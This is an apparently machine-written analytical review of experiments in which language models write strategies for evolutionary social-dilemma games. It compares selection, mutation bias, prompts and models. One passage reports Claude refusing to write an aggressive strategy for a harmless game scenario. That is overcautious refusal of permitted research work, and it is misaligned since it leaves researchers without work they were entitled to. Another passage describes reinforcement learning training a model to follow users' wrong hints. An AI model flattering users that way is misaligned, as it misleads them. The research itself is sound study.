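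The first populations in both markets were far from breaking even. An agent in the accuracy market breaks even if it gets 80% of its answers right, and the first populations got 37% right. An agent in the token market breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, and the first populations used about 309.

The neutral condition had no money at all. Two agents chosen at random left in each round, and their replacements inherited rewritten prompts from parents that were also chosen at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

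| | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The bottom row is the most useful one for interpreting the Donor Game. Accuracy rose by 29 points although nothing rewarded it. The p-value for this rise is 0.039 on its own and 0.117 after a correction for the twelve tests in the paper, so Pilgrim and colleagues don't count it as significant, but they say they can't rule out some mutation bias. Ten runs are too few to show that there is no bias, and the rise is hard to ignore because it is half as large as the one in the accuracy market.

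Comparing the final rounds shows which changes can be attributed to selection. Accuracy ended significantly higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, and both accuracy and token use ended significantly lower in the token market than in the neutral condition. But token use in the accuracy market (443) was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition (383). Without the neutral condition as a control, the accuracy market's rise from 312 to 443 tokens (corrected p = 0.016) would have looked like a clear effect of selection.

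Subtracting the full 29-point neutral change from the accuracy market's 57 points would leave 28 for selection, which is probably an underestimate. The accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average, against two in the neutral condition, so there were fewer chances for mutation bias to occur. If the bias grows in proportion to the number of replacements, it would account for about 11 of the 57 points. The token market replaced 1.99 agents per round, so comparing it with the neutral condition is much fairer.

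Family trees support the same conclusion for the token market. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from just one of the twenty founders. This never happened in the neutral condition, where an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants at the end. Turnover was almost equal, so chance replacement can't explain the difference.

One weakness is that all agents in a run face the same problem in each round, so final accuracy in each condition is measured on only ten problems. Pilgrim and colleagues reused the same problems across conditions, so the comparisons between conditions are fair, but some of the change from round 1 to round 25 may be due to the problems being easier or harder.

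The experiment provides a usable control, but it can't show how models differ in cooperation because it used only one model and gave its agents no way to help or exploit each other.

Moving the neutral condition to the Donor Game would also take care. If an experimenter picked survivors at random but still showed newcomers the survivors' scores, a newcomer could follow the advice of the richest ones, which would reintroduce selection through the model's own reasoning. Hiding the scores prevents this but changes the prompt, which might affect generosity. Running both versions would show how much of the growth comes from showing models the scores.

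### Where repeated rewriting leads

Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral populations drifted towards longer and more accurate answers. Other evidence also suggests that models have preferred end points when they rewrite things repeatedly. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models rewrite short programs that move an agent around a grid. Each chain ran for 300 rewrites and accepted every valid version, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already occurred, and changes were mostly limited to details such as swapping left for right. A conventional method that replaces a random part of the program with a random new part produced no comparable convergence.

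How fast the chains converged depended on the prompt's wording and the model. This is a reason to expect mutation bias to differ between models in the Donor Game too, although the study measured the structure of programs, not how cooperative they were. The closest parallel in ordinary text is work by Perez and colleagues, summarised by Gurkan and colleagues, in which models rewrote one another's texts in chains and properties such as toxicity and positivity settled at characteristic levels.

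If generosity behaves in the same way, mutation bias depends on how much the population already donates. A model whose rewrites tend towards donating 60% would raise donations in a population that starts at 40% and lower them in one that starts at 80%. A bias measured in the first generation might therefore vanish or reverse by the tenth. Convergence would also reduce the variation between strategies that selection needs.

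### Traits that change together

In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, accuracy collapsed even though selection did not directly reward wrong answers. It favoured short answers, which are usually wrong on these problems because the model skips the working. The prompts from the last rounds show this. Agents in the token market had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market had "Work through each problem step by step".

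In biology, correlated traits are characteristics that change together because of a shared mechanism. The correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents that answered at least one problem. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so Pilgrim and colleagues conclude that the link comes from the model rather than from selection.

The Price equation explains why such side effects are so common: its selection term is positive for every trait that correlates with fitness, whether or not the trait causes it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its highly rewarded outputs more likely. In their main example, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended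 only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test, because agreeing with the user had often coincided with a correct answer during training.

Soubki and colleagues could attribute this change to selection because their transmission term is zero. A given answer that follows a wrong hint counts as following it whichever version of the model produced it. The Donor Game lacks this property because the same strategy can lead to different donations with different partners.

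Even if cooperation rises clearly more than in the neutral condition, selection may have favoured a trait correlated with cooperation rather than cooperation itself. Perhaps Claude's strategies earned more in the Donor Game because they were more detailed, and just happened to be more generous too, which GPT-4o's were not. The reverse could happen when agents pay for every token. Judging a partner by its past behaviour takes reasoning, so charging for tokens might select against reciprocity without anyone intending it. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test this, but their token market shows how quickly such a side effect can appear.

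### Inherited cooperation in a single model

Before the Donor Game experiment, Suzuki and Arita (2023) simulated the evolution of cooperative and selfish agents defined by text. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior using a large language model*, they gave each of 30 agents a gene in the form of a personality description of about ten words, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals." Given this description, Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, chose a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma for each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. These moves formed the agent's fixed strategy. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their payoffs for 1,000 generations.

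In Suzuki and Arita's model, Llama 2 rephrased an inherited description with a probability of 5%, and a random draw decided whether it should make the description more cooperative or more selfish. This balances the instructions but not necessarily their effects, since Llama 2 might make bigger changes in one direction. Any remaining bias matters much less per generation than in the Donor Game, where half of each generation has newly written strategies. If rewriting adds 6 points of cooperation on average, it raises the population's mean by 3 points per generation in the Donor Game and by 0.3 points in Suzuki and Arita's model. Even 0.3 points per generation could add up over 1,000 generations, unless selection opposed it.

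In the published version, under the same title, Suzuki and Arita (2024) report 15 trials in which agents cooperated 31% of the time on average. Cooperation didn't settle at a stable level. In one trial, it stayed around 5% until roughly generation 300, jumped to about 55% within 50 generations, peaked at about 75% near generation 850 and then dropped to 15%. A short experiment run during one of these swings would show a strong trend up or down. The study is mainly of interest for its method, because Llama 2 is long out of date and Suzuki and Arita left comparisons between language models to future work.

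*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* also uses one model, GPT-4o, but varies the language and the network. Fifty agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a network, using strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi. The strategies replicate and mutate over 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network, whereas GPT-4o's donations in the Donor Game started low and fell. The game, the network and the way strategies spread all differ between the two experiments, so the contrast can't be attributed to any one of them. Because the results differ, the claim that GPT-4o doesn't evolve cooperation means little without a description of the experiment.

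Cooperation also varied considerably within the study, depending on the network and the language. It was highest on scale-free networks, in which a few agents have many neighbours and most have few. It fluctuated widely when every agent was connected to every other or when all were connected through one central agent. The French populations were the most volatile, the Hindi ones drifted towards defection, and the English ones kept a balanced mix of strategies. Since the model was the same throughout, a comparison of two models in English on one network could easily come out differently in Hindi or on another network.

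In the study, more cooperative agents also had higher fitness on most networks, although the strength of this correlation varied with the language. A positive correlation implies a positive selection term. If the correlation was also positive in the Hindi populations, their shift towards defection would have to come from the copying step or from changing partners, as in the right-hand column of the invented example. Separate figures for selection and transmission in each language would show whether this was the case.

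### Testing newcomers against fixed partners

Vallinder and Hughes proposed a fixed-background test for mutation bias without working out the details, but it could work as follows. An experimenter takes the survivors' strategies from one generation and has the model write many newcomers' strategies from them. Eleven agents with frozen strategies form the background. The twelfth agent uses a survivor's strategy in some games and a newcomer's in others, and the experimenter compares how much it donates with each. Because the background strategies never change, a consistent difference must come from the rewriting.

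Agents with frozen strategies can still react to the twelfth agent, the one being tested. If it donates little, its partners might donate less too, and it might then respond to that. A stricter version would replace the other eleven agents with scripted donation histories and ask the tested agent only how much it would give. This would also take less compute, since the agents wouldn't have to play a whole game.

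The two Claude strategies that Vallinder and Hughes printed illustrate what such a test can detect. If every partner had always given 60%, the first-generation strategy would give 60% and the tenth-generation strategy 79%, leaving out small adjustments. The strategies themselves had become more generous, so Claude's agents in that run weren't just responding to more generous partners. But nine rounds of selection and rewriting separate the two strategies, and the 19-point difference could have come from either. To tell them apart, the test has to compare parents with their immediate offspring.

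The test should also use several backgrounds, such as partners who give 20%, 50% and 80%, in case the bias depends on how generous the population already is. Every model should rewrite the same strategies so that the models can be compared. In the original runs, Claude's newcomers read fairly generous strategies written by Claude, while GPT-4o's newcomers read stingy ones written by GPT-4o, so their edits could have differed just because the originals did. If Claude still made the strategies more generous and GPT-4o still made them less generous when both read identical text, that would be good evidence that their mutation biases differ, regardless of any additional effect from selection.

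## Written strategies competing in small populations

In the 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote every strategy before evolution began, and selection changed only how many players used each kind. Mutation bias therefore couldn't arise, which makes the results much easier to interpret than those of the Donor Game. But the results depend on one fixed set of strategies per model and prompt, which may not be typical of what the model would write if prompted again.

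### From a prompt to a set of players

With 25 strategies for each attitude (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), a library holds 75. Willis and colleagues built a separate library for each of three prompt styles:

- **Default** explains the game and asks for a strategy directly.
- **Refine** starts from a default strategy, asks the model to criticise it, and then has the model rewrite it in light of the criticism.
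- **Prose** describes a situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, without any game theory. The model writes a general plan and only afterwards adapts it to the game.

When GPT-4o's code for a strategy had a bug, Willis and colleagues fixed it by hand if the intention was clear, and otherwise asked for a new strategy. Payne and Alloui-Cros have models choose one move at a time. Willis and colleagues preferred whole strategies because earlier research had found that models choosing single moves miss simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies their last move. Users can also inspect and test code before they deploy it.

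The strategies Claude wrote often compared the player's running score with the opponent's, but GPT-4o's did not. Claude also frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario in which academics could hide findings from a colleague. It stopped refusing when Willis and colleagues changed the setting to commercial engineering.

The prompts specified each strategy's attitude but didn't guarantee it, so Willis and colleagues checked how the strategies behaved. With the default prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% of rounds against cooperative ones, and Claude's in 15%. Cooperative and neutral strategies were almost impossible to distinguish. Both usually opened with cooperation, followed something close to Tit-for-Tat, and cooperated with each other in nearly every round, so the populations in effect contained two types of player instead of three. Willis and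 colleagues suggest that the models either can't distinguish the two attitudes in this game or lean towards cooperation even when asked to be neutral.

### One step of the Moran process

Each population has twelve players. The balanced start has four players of each attitude (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), and the other start has eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral. For every match, which lasts 1,000 rounds, each player draws a new strategy that matches its attitude.

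When everybody has played everybody else, the simulation applies a Moran process: it picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to total payoff, and the copy then replaces one of the twelve chosen at random, regardless of payoff. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) used the same procedure to compare 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14 players. The simulation repeats these steps until fixation, when one attitude has taken over the whole population. Copies are exact, so an attitude that dies out can't come back.

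The payoffs of GPT-4o's default strategies show how gentle selection is. In a balanced population, an aggressive player meets three other aggressive players, four cooperative ones and four neutral ones. It earns 1.81, 2.09 and 2.26 points a round against them respectively, so its eleven matches add up to 3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.83 points per round played. The same sum for the other attitudes gives these chances of being copied:

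| Attitude | Payoff summed over 11 matches | Chance that the copied player has this attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 22.83 | 29.6% |
| Cooperative | 27.16 | 35.2% |
| Neutral | 27.13 | 35.2% |

The number of aggressive players rises when the simulation copies an aggressive player and removes one of the others, which has a probability of 0.296 × 8/12, or 19.7%. It falls with a probability of 0.704 × 4/12, or 23.5%, and stays the same in the other 57% of steps. On average, selection reduces the number of aggressive players by about 0.04 per step, an effect that chance can easily outweigh.

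If all payoffs were equal, the outcome would depend only on chance, and each of the twelve founders would have a 1/12 chance of being the ancestor of the final population. Four aggressive founders would take over in 4/12 of runs, or 33%, and eight would take over in 67%. Knight and colleagues give the general rule that *i* players out of *N* reach fixation with probability *i*/*N*. This rule can replace a neutral condition, with no extra runs, because strategies are copied exactly and there is no mutation bias to measure.

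Runs that start with an aggressive majority are a good test of this reasoning. With eight aggressive players, GPT-4o's default payoffs add up to 21.37 for an aggressive player, 21.38 for a cooperative one and 21.37 for a neutral one. Selection therefore favours no strategy initially, and aggressive players took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly what chance predicts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the sums are 16.64, 20.23 and 20.70, and aggressive players took over in only 36% of runs.

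Cooperators do slightly worse in small populations than in large ones. In a large population with GPT-4o's payoffs, cooperators outscore aggressive players once they make up about 22% of the population. Among twelve players, the two sides score equally only when four (33%) are non-aggressive. The difference arises mainly because players don't play against themselves, so each of the four non-aggressive players has three non-aggressive partners, while each aggressive player has four.

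### Six models under the default prompt

In 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar extended the experiment to GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro), and raised the number of runs per condition from 100 to 500. The outcomes below are from a balanced start with the default prompt. The last column gives results for a version of the game with random errors.

| Model | Aggressive takeovers | Cooperative takeovers | Neutral takeovers | Cooperative takeovers with noise |
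|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 53% | 33% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 49% | 47% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 49% | about 49% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 42% | 45% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 53% | 45% | 46% |

Without noise, aggressive strategies took over far less often than the 33% expected by chance, whichever model wrote them. Claude's results barely changed from one generation to the next. GPT-5.4 Mini looks better than GPT-4o, but that may not hold in other games. Willis and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups and found that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes when agents put individual gain first.

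Zúñiga Bolívar reports that cooperative takeovers were the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and interprets this as a persistent cooperative bias. The count is less informative than it seems because cooperative and neutral strategies behave so similarly that which of them wins is often close to random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the default prompt fell only four runs out of 500 short of being included in the count. GPT-4o's cooperative and neutral strategies earned practically the same payoffs, and a split at least as uneven as its 53 to 33 would happen by chance about one time in 25. The share of aggressive takeovers is a better summary because aggressive strategies behave differently from the other two.

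### A ratio of payoffs

To compare how well a model writes the two kinds of strategy, Zúñiga Bolívar divides the average payoff of its aggressive strategies by that of its cooperative ones. Each average gives equal weight to aggressive, cooperative and neutral opponents. For GPT-4o's default strategies, the calculation is:

(1.81 + 2.09 + 2.26) / (1.55 + 3.00 + 2.99) = 6.16 / 7.54 = 0.82

A ratio of 1 means that aggressive and cooperative strategies earn the same, and a lower ratio means that cooperative ones earn more. GPT-5.4 Mini's ratio under the default prompt is 0.454, which is close to the lowest value one would expect. Suppose its cooperative strategies earn 3 points a round against cooperative and neutral opponents and, because they retaliate, 1 point against aggressive ones. Their average is then 7/3, or 2.33. An aggressive strategy that only gets mutual defection earns 1 point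 against every opponent, for a ratio of 1 / 2.33 = 0.43. On the same assumption, a ratio of 0.454 means that GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies average about 1.06 points, so they gain almost nothing from being aggressive.

However, the ratio is a poor guide to what happens when aggressive players are in the majority, because it averages away differences in how strategies perform against aggressive opponents. GPT-4o's Prose strategies have a ratio of 0.81, almost the same as its default ones. Yet from the aggressive-majority start, aggression took over in 35% of runs with the Prose strategies and in 66% with the default ones. Against an aggressive opponent, GPT-4o's default aggressive strategies earn more than its default cooperative ones (1.81 versus 1.55), so an aggressive majority can sustain itself. With Prose, the aggressive strategies earn less than the cooperative ones (1.65 versus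 2.08), so even a single cooperative player has an advantage.

### What self-refinement changes

The Refine prompt narrowed the gap between aggressive and cooperative payoffs in every model in the two studies. The ratio of aggressive to cooperative payoffs, calculated from the published figures, rose from 0.82 to 0.87 for GPT-4o and from 0.60 to 0.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the newer group of models, it reached 0.925 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.913 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Willis and colleagues warn that the narrower gap could be dangerous because it makes aggression more viable.

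The warning needs some qualification, because the refined strategies were also less aggressive. For GPT-4o, two aggressive strategies that met earned 1.81 points each before refinement and 2.20 after, so they cooperated more. A cooperative strategy that met an aggressive one earned 1.55 before and 2.53 after. A population taken over by the refined aggressive strategies would therefore be better off than one taken over by the originals.

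The same probably explains much of the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6. From the aggressive-majority start without noise, aggressive takeovers rose from 12% with the default prompt to 59% with Refine. But the gap between the cooperation rates of its cooperative and aggressive strategies shrank from 56 percentage points to 16. If the two attitudes behaved identically, aggression would take over 67% of the time by chance, not far above the observed 59%. A high takeover rate can therefore come from a model that writes effective exploiters or from one whose "aggressive" strategies hardly exploit anybody. To tell these apart, one would need to report how much the players earn after the takeover.

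For GPT-4o, the effect of refinement depended on the starting population. Aggressive takeovers rose from 14% to 19% when the population started balanced, but fell from 66% to 49% when it started with an aggressive majority. Refined aggressive strategies did better overall, but cooperating had become the better response to them.

### When moves go wrong

In the noisy version of the game, each player's chosen move has a 10% chance of switching to the opposite one. At least one of the two moves is switched in 19% of rounds.

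Tit-for-Tat does poorly when players make errors. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) explains that after one error, two Tit-for-Tat players take turns defecting until another error occurs. While they alternate, they average 2.5 points each, instead of the 3 they get from mutual cooperation. Another error can trap them in mutual defection, where they each get 1. In the long run all four combinations of moves become equally common, so the average is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. Two players who always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 with the same amount of noise.

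*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) discusses three ways to deal with moves made by mistake. A generous player sometimes cooperates after a defection. A contrite player doesn't retaliate when the other player is only punishing it for its own mistake. A Pavlov player changes its move whenever its last payoff was low.

GPT-4o's cooperative default strategies averaged 2.62 points with each other under noise, clearly better than plain Tit-for-Tat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's averaged only 2.07. But its Prose strategies averaged 2.51, so Claude could write forgiving strategies but didn't when the prompt used the language of game theory.

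From a balanced start, noise raised how often aggressive strategies took over from 4% to 15% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 14% to 16% for GPT-4o. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise disguises exploitation, since a defection might be a mistake and retaliation is harder to justify. For Claude's default strategies, the payoffs point to a simpler explanation, that noise shrank the cooperative strategies' advantage and so moved the outcome closer to chance. Cooperative strategies lost about 0.9 points a round among themselves, while aggressive strategies earned almost the same against cooperative ones (1.42 points without noise and 1.45 with it).

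That can't be the whole explanation for some newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, ran the same design on models from four Chinese companies. These are the results for the default prompt and a balanced start, without noise and then with it:

| Model | Aggressive takeovers | Cooperative takeovers | Neutral takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% → 42% | 47% → 29% | 44% → 30% |
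| Qwen3-Max | 1% → 44% | 46% → 28% | 53% → 28% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% → 28% | 49% → 35% | 49% → 37% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% → 35% | 49% → 35% | 43% → 30% |

In noisy games, aggressive strategies from DeepSeek and Qwen took over more often than the 33% expected by chance, so selection favoured them. Qwen had the fewest aggressive takeovers of the four models without noise and the most with it, so a ranking based only on games without noise would have put Qwen first. Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated. Without noise, its cooperative strategies responded by defecting almost every time, which held the aggressive ones to about 1 point a round.

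The models wrote a separate library of strategies for the noisy game, so some of the change each arrow shows could come from differences between the libraries rather than from the noise. Running the old library with noise and the new one without it would separate the two effects.

### Does the provider matter most?

Zúñiga Bolívar's first study concludes that the company behind a model is the strongest correlate of the outcome. As evidence, it contrasts Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 77% aggressive takeovers, with GPT-5.4 Mini, which reached 70% cooperative ones. But these figures come from different conditions. The 77% comes from the Prose prompt with noise and an aggressive majority, and the 70% comes from the Refine prompt without noise and with a balanced start.

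With the default prompt, no noise and a balanced start, three of the four newer models had an aggressive takeover rate of 2%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 14%, differed significantly from the others, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash, also made by Google. Google was the only provider with two models in the study, so this is the only comparison within a provider, and it counts against the conclusion.

The prompt affected the results at least as much as the choice of model. When populations started with an aggressive majority and there was no noise, the rate of aggressive takeovers ranged from 12% to 36% across the four models under the default prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, it ranged from 12% to 59% depending on the prompt style.

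The Chinese models show something similar, although *Not a Monolith* concludes that the laboratory determines how cooperative a model's strategies are. It found that four of the six pairwise differences in aggressive takeovers were significant and sorted the models into a resistant pair (Kimi and Qwen) and a susceptible pair (DeepSeek and GLM). That test used only the default prompt and a balanced start. From an aggressive majority without noise, the aggressive takeovers were:

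| Prompt | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3-Max | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 37% | 19% | 17% | 45% |
| Refine | 44% | 43% | 38% | 55% |
| Prose | 48% | 36% | 57% | 70% |

Kimi was the most resistant model under two of the prompts but less resistant than DeepSeek under Prose. By sums of squares, the prompt accounts for about 46% of the variation among these twelve numbers, the model for 40%, and the particular combination of the two for the rest. GLM was the most susceptible model under every prompt, but predicting the outcome requires knowing the prompt as well as the model. With only one model per laboratory, these results can't distinguish the effect of the laboratory from that of the model.

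Each population also contained strategies from only one model, so these results can't show whether GLM's aggressive strategies would succeed against Kimi's cooperative ones. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves mixed populations to future work.

### Who turns the strategies into code

Another reason for caution about the differences between the newer Western models is that, in Zúñiga Bolívar's first study, each provider's model turned its own strategies into code. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other 41% of the time, which might reflect either the strategies it described or how it translated them into code. The study says it follows the original protocol exactly, and *Not a Monolith* mistakenly states that the original also let each provider's model code its own strategies. Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o to code both models' strategies because they weren't trying to measure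 coding ability.

*Not a Monolith* uses GPT-5.4 Mini to code all the strategies written by the four Chinese models, so differences between those models can't come from their own coding skills. GPT-5.4 Mini might still understand one model's writing style better than another's.

To check whether the coder affected the result, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 recode 8 of the 75 strategies in each library used from the balanced start without noise. Under the default prompt, aggressive takeovers changed by at most 4 percentage points, and the study concludes that the result doesn't depend on the coder. But about nine tenths of the code was unchanged, so one would expect similar results. DeepSeek V4 Pro's aggressive takeovers rose from 9% to 13%, about two standard errors, after only eight strategies were recoded. Recoding the whole library would be a much better test.

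In five of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, the recoding also changed whether cooperative or neutral takeovers were more common. This is more evidence that the difference between those two outcomes means little.

### What 500 repeats measure

With 500 runs per condition, the standard error of a takeover rate is at most about 2.2 percentage points. Every run draws on the same library of 75 strategies, so this error reflects only chance in the matches and in the copying. It does not include how much the rate would vary if the model wrote a new library.

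In fact, the payoffs alone predict the takeover rates quite well. Suppose that cooperative and neutral players count as one type. Let γₖ be the average payoff of a non-aggressive player divided by that of an aggressive one when *k* of the twelve players are aggressive. A standard formula, which Knight and colleagues also use, then gives the chance that aggression takes over from a start with *i* aggressive players:

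xᵢ = (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γᵢ₋₁) / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ₁₁)

If payoffs are always equal, every γ is 1 and the formula reduces to *i*/12. Putting in the published payoffs for the default prompt without noise gives these results:

| Model | Balanced start, calculated | Balanced start, simulated | Aggressive majority, calculated | Aggressive majority, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21% | 14% | 61% | 66% |
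| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 4% | 36% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 1% | 20% | 19% |
| GLM-5.1 | 9% | 8% | 41% | 45% |

All the calculated rates are within two standard errors of the simulated ones. Knight and colleagues found that the formula can fail when strategies involve randomness, so it can't fully replace simulation. But in these cases the simulations added very little to what could be calculated from the payoffs, and running more of them would add even less.

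Neither study measured how much the payoffs would change if the same model wrote another 75 strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar reports a highly significant difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini (z = 7.24). The test shows that the two libraries of strategies differ, but as a comparison of the models it has a sample of only one library each. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that the conclusions apply only to the libraries in the study.

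An error in the first version of that study suggests how much the library can matter. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's libraries had only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. After Zúñiga Bolívar regenerated them in full, the most common outcome for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Refine changed from neutral to cooperative takeover. Because so many strategies had been missing, this change probably exaggerates the difference between two complete libraries.

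The size of the problem likely varies between models. All 25 of Qwen3-Max's default strategies for a given attitude had cooperation rates in the same tenth of the scale, so a second library might look much like the first. GLM-5.1's refined strategies varied far more, and a new set could easily have different payoffs.

The first study is unclear about how many runs it included. It describes 48 conditions with 500 runs each, or 24,000 in total, but its conclusion gives a total of 4,800. That figure fits 100 runs per condition and is probably left over from an earlier version, since the study mentions results from 100 runs that changed when the number rose to 500. With only 100 runs per condition, the largest standard error would be about 5 percentage points instead of 2.2. The difference between 14% and 2% would still be significant, but many of the smaller differences would not.

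A first check would be to repeatedly draw 25 strategies per attitude at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the takeover rates each time. This would show how much the results depend on a few unusual strategies, without any new requests to the model. Generating new libraries would be a better check. All 1,800 strategies for the four Chinese models cost $39.90, so another library of 75 would cost about $1.66.

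## Large groups in which users copy the more successful assistants

In 2026, Willis and colleagues extended their two-player design to groups of 4 to 256 players. They then simulated 512 users who could switch to whichever AI assistant was earning more. In groups of 64, most users ended up with selfish strategies and the groups did badly in all three games. How strongly users responded to payoffs partly determined which model spread furthest.

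### Three games for groups of any size

Each game lasts 20 rounds, and in every round each player either cooperates or defects. In the Public Goods Game, a player has one unit per round and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pot. The pot doubles, and all players get an equal share of it, including those who contributed nothing.

In the Collective Risk game, players contribute towards a shared target. If the group misses it, the contributions are wasted and a disaster threatens what the players have kept. In the Common Pool Resource game, players draw on a stock that can recover, such as a fishery, and cooperating means taking less.

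Players are anonymous. After each round they learn how many of the others cooperated, but not which ones. They therefore can't build reputations, or punish a free-rider without hurting everyone else. But anonymity makes the strategies easier to study. With three opponents, each round has four possible counts, so six rounds have 4⁶ = 4,096 possible histories, compared with 8⁶ = 262,144 if players could see who did what.

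Willis and colleagues used the small, cheap models Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 strategies for every combination of game and attitude (selfish or collective), or 9,216 in total. The two-player experiment had only 25 for each combination of attitude and prompt style.

Each model first described a strategy in words and then wrote the code for it, so coding skill may affect the comparison, as in Zúñiga Bolívar's first study. The prompt also asked what the strategy should do in the last round. Selfish strategies from all three models almost always defect in that round, and the question may have encouraged this.

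### What a contribution returns

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of social norms among language models, gives the standard formula for a player's return on each unit contributed to a public good: the multiplier divided by the group size. *Behavior is Not Enough* calls this the marginal per capita return. With a multiplier of 2, it falls quickly as the group grows:

| Group size | Returned to the giver | Net cost of contributing |
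|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Each player earns 2 points a round if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does, whether the group has 4 players or 256. But to earn as much as if nobody had contributed, a contributor needs one other contributor in a group of 4 and 31 others in a group of 64.

Because the multiplier stays at 2, the return falls as groups grow, so these results can't separate the effect of group size from that of a lower return. *Coopshift* (2026) points out that experiments with people have varied the two separately. Here, raising the multiplier to 32 in groups of 64 would restore the return of 0.5. Willis and colleagues repeated one analysis with a multiplier of 3 in the first version of their paper and got very similar results, but in a group of 64 this raises the return only from 0.03 to 0.05.

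### Behavioural fingerprints

To compare how the strategies behave, Willis and colleagues tested them on every possible history of their opponents' cooperation in a four-player game of seven rounds. They then measured how far apart different sets of strategies were. For each attitude they had used four different words in the prompts, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for collective strategies or "opportunistic" and "self-interested" for selfish ones. Averaging the published distances over the four collective words shows how much a model's collective strategies differ from its selfish ones:

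| Model | Public Goods | Collective Risk | Common Pool Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

In every game, Gemini's strategies differ the least between the selfish and collective attitudes. Its selfish strategies are the most cooperative of the three models', and its collective strategies are the least cooperative. In later rounds of the Common Pool Resource game, Claude's selfish strategies unexpectedly cooperate more than its collective ones, probably because the selfish strategies have depleted the stock by then and it can recover only if they take less.

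The exact word also matters. In the Common Pool Resource game, all three models' strategies for the word "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to the other collective ones. A researcher who tested only this word could easily have concluded that the models don't distinguish the two attitudes in that game.

Willis and colleagues also printed the most typical strategy of each kind for the Public Goods Game. The three collective ones all start by contributing but differ in how they handle a shortfall:

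- GPT's contributes as long as at least half the group did so in the previous round, and otherwise defects.
- Gemini's has a similar threshold, but after defecting it has a 50% chance of contributing again in each later round, except the last.
- Claude's becomes less likely to contribute as cooperation falls, but the probability never drops below 25%.

A group of players using GPT's strategy would never recover once fewer than half of them contributed. Gemini's and Claude's strategies can restart cooperation, but they may also give free-riders more to exploit.

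The typical selfish strategies start by defecting but may cooperate later. For example, GPT's strategy starts contributing once at least half of the other players have contributed for two rounds in a row. If fewer than half of them contribute for two rounds in a row, it never contributes again.

### Welfare as the selfish share grows

In the second analysis, Willis and colleagues mixed a model's collective and selfish strategies in different proportions. They measured welfare efficiency, which is where a group's total payoff falls between the worst possible (0%) and the best possible (100%). In the Public Goods Game, this equals the share of possible contributions that players make.

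The printed GPT strategies show how suddenly welfare can collapse. If all four players in a group use one of these two strategies, the rules give the following results over 20 rounds:

| Selfish players out of four | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 1% |
| 4 | 0% |

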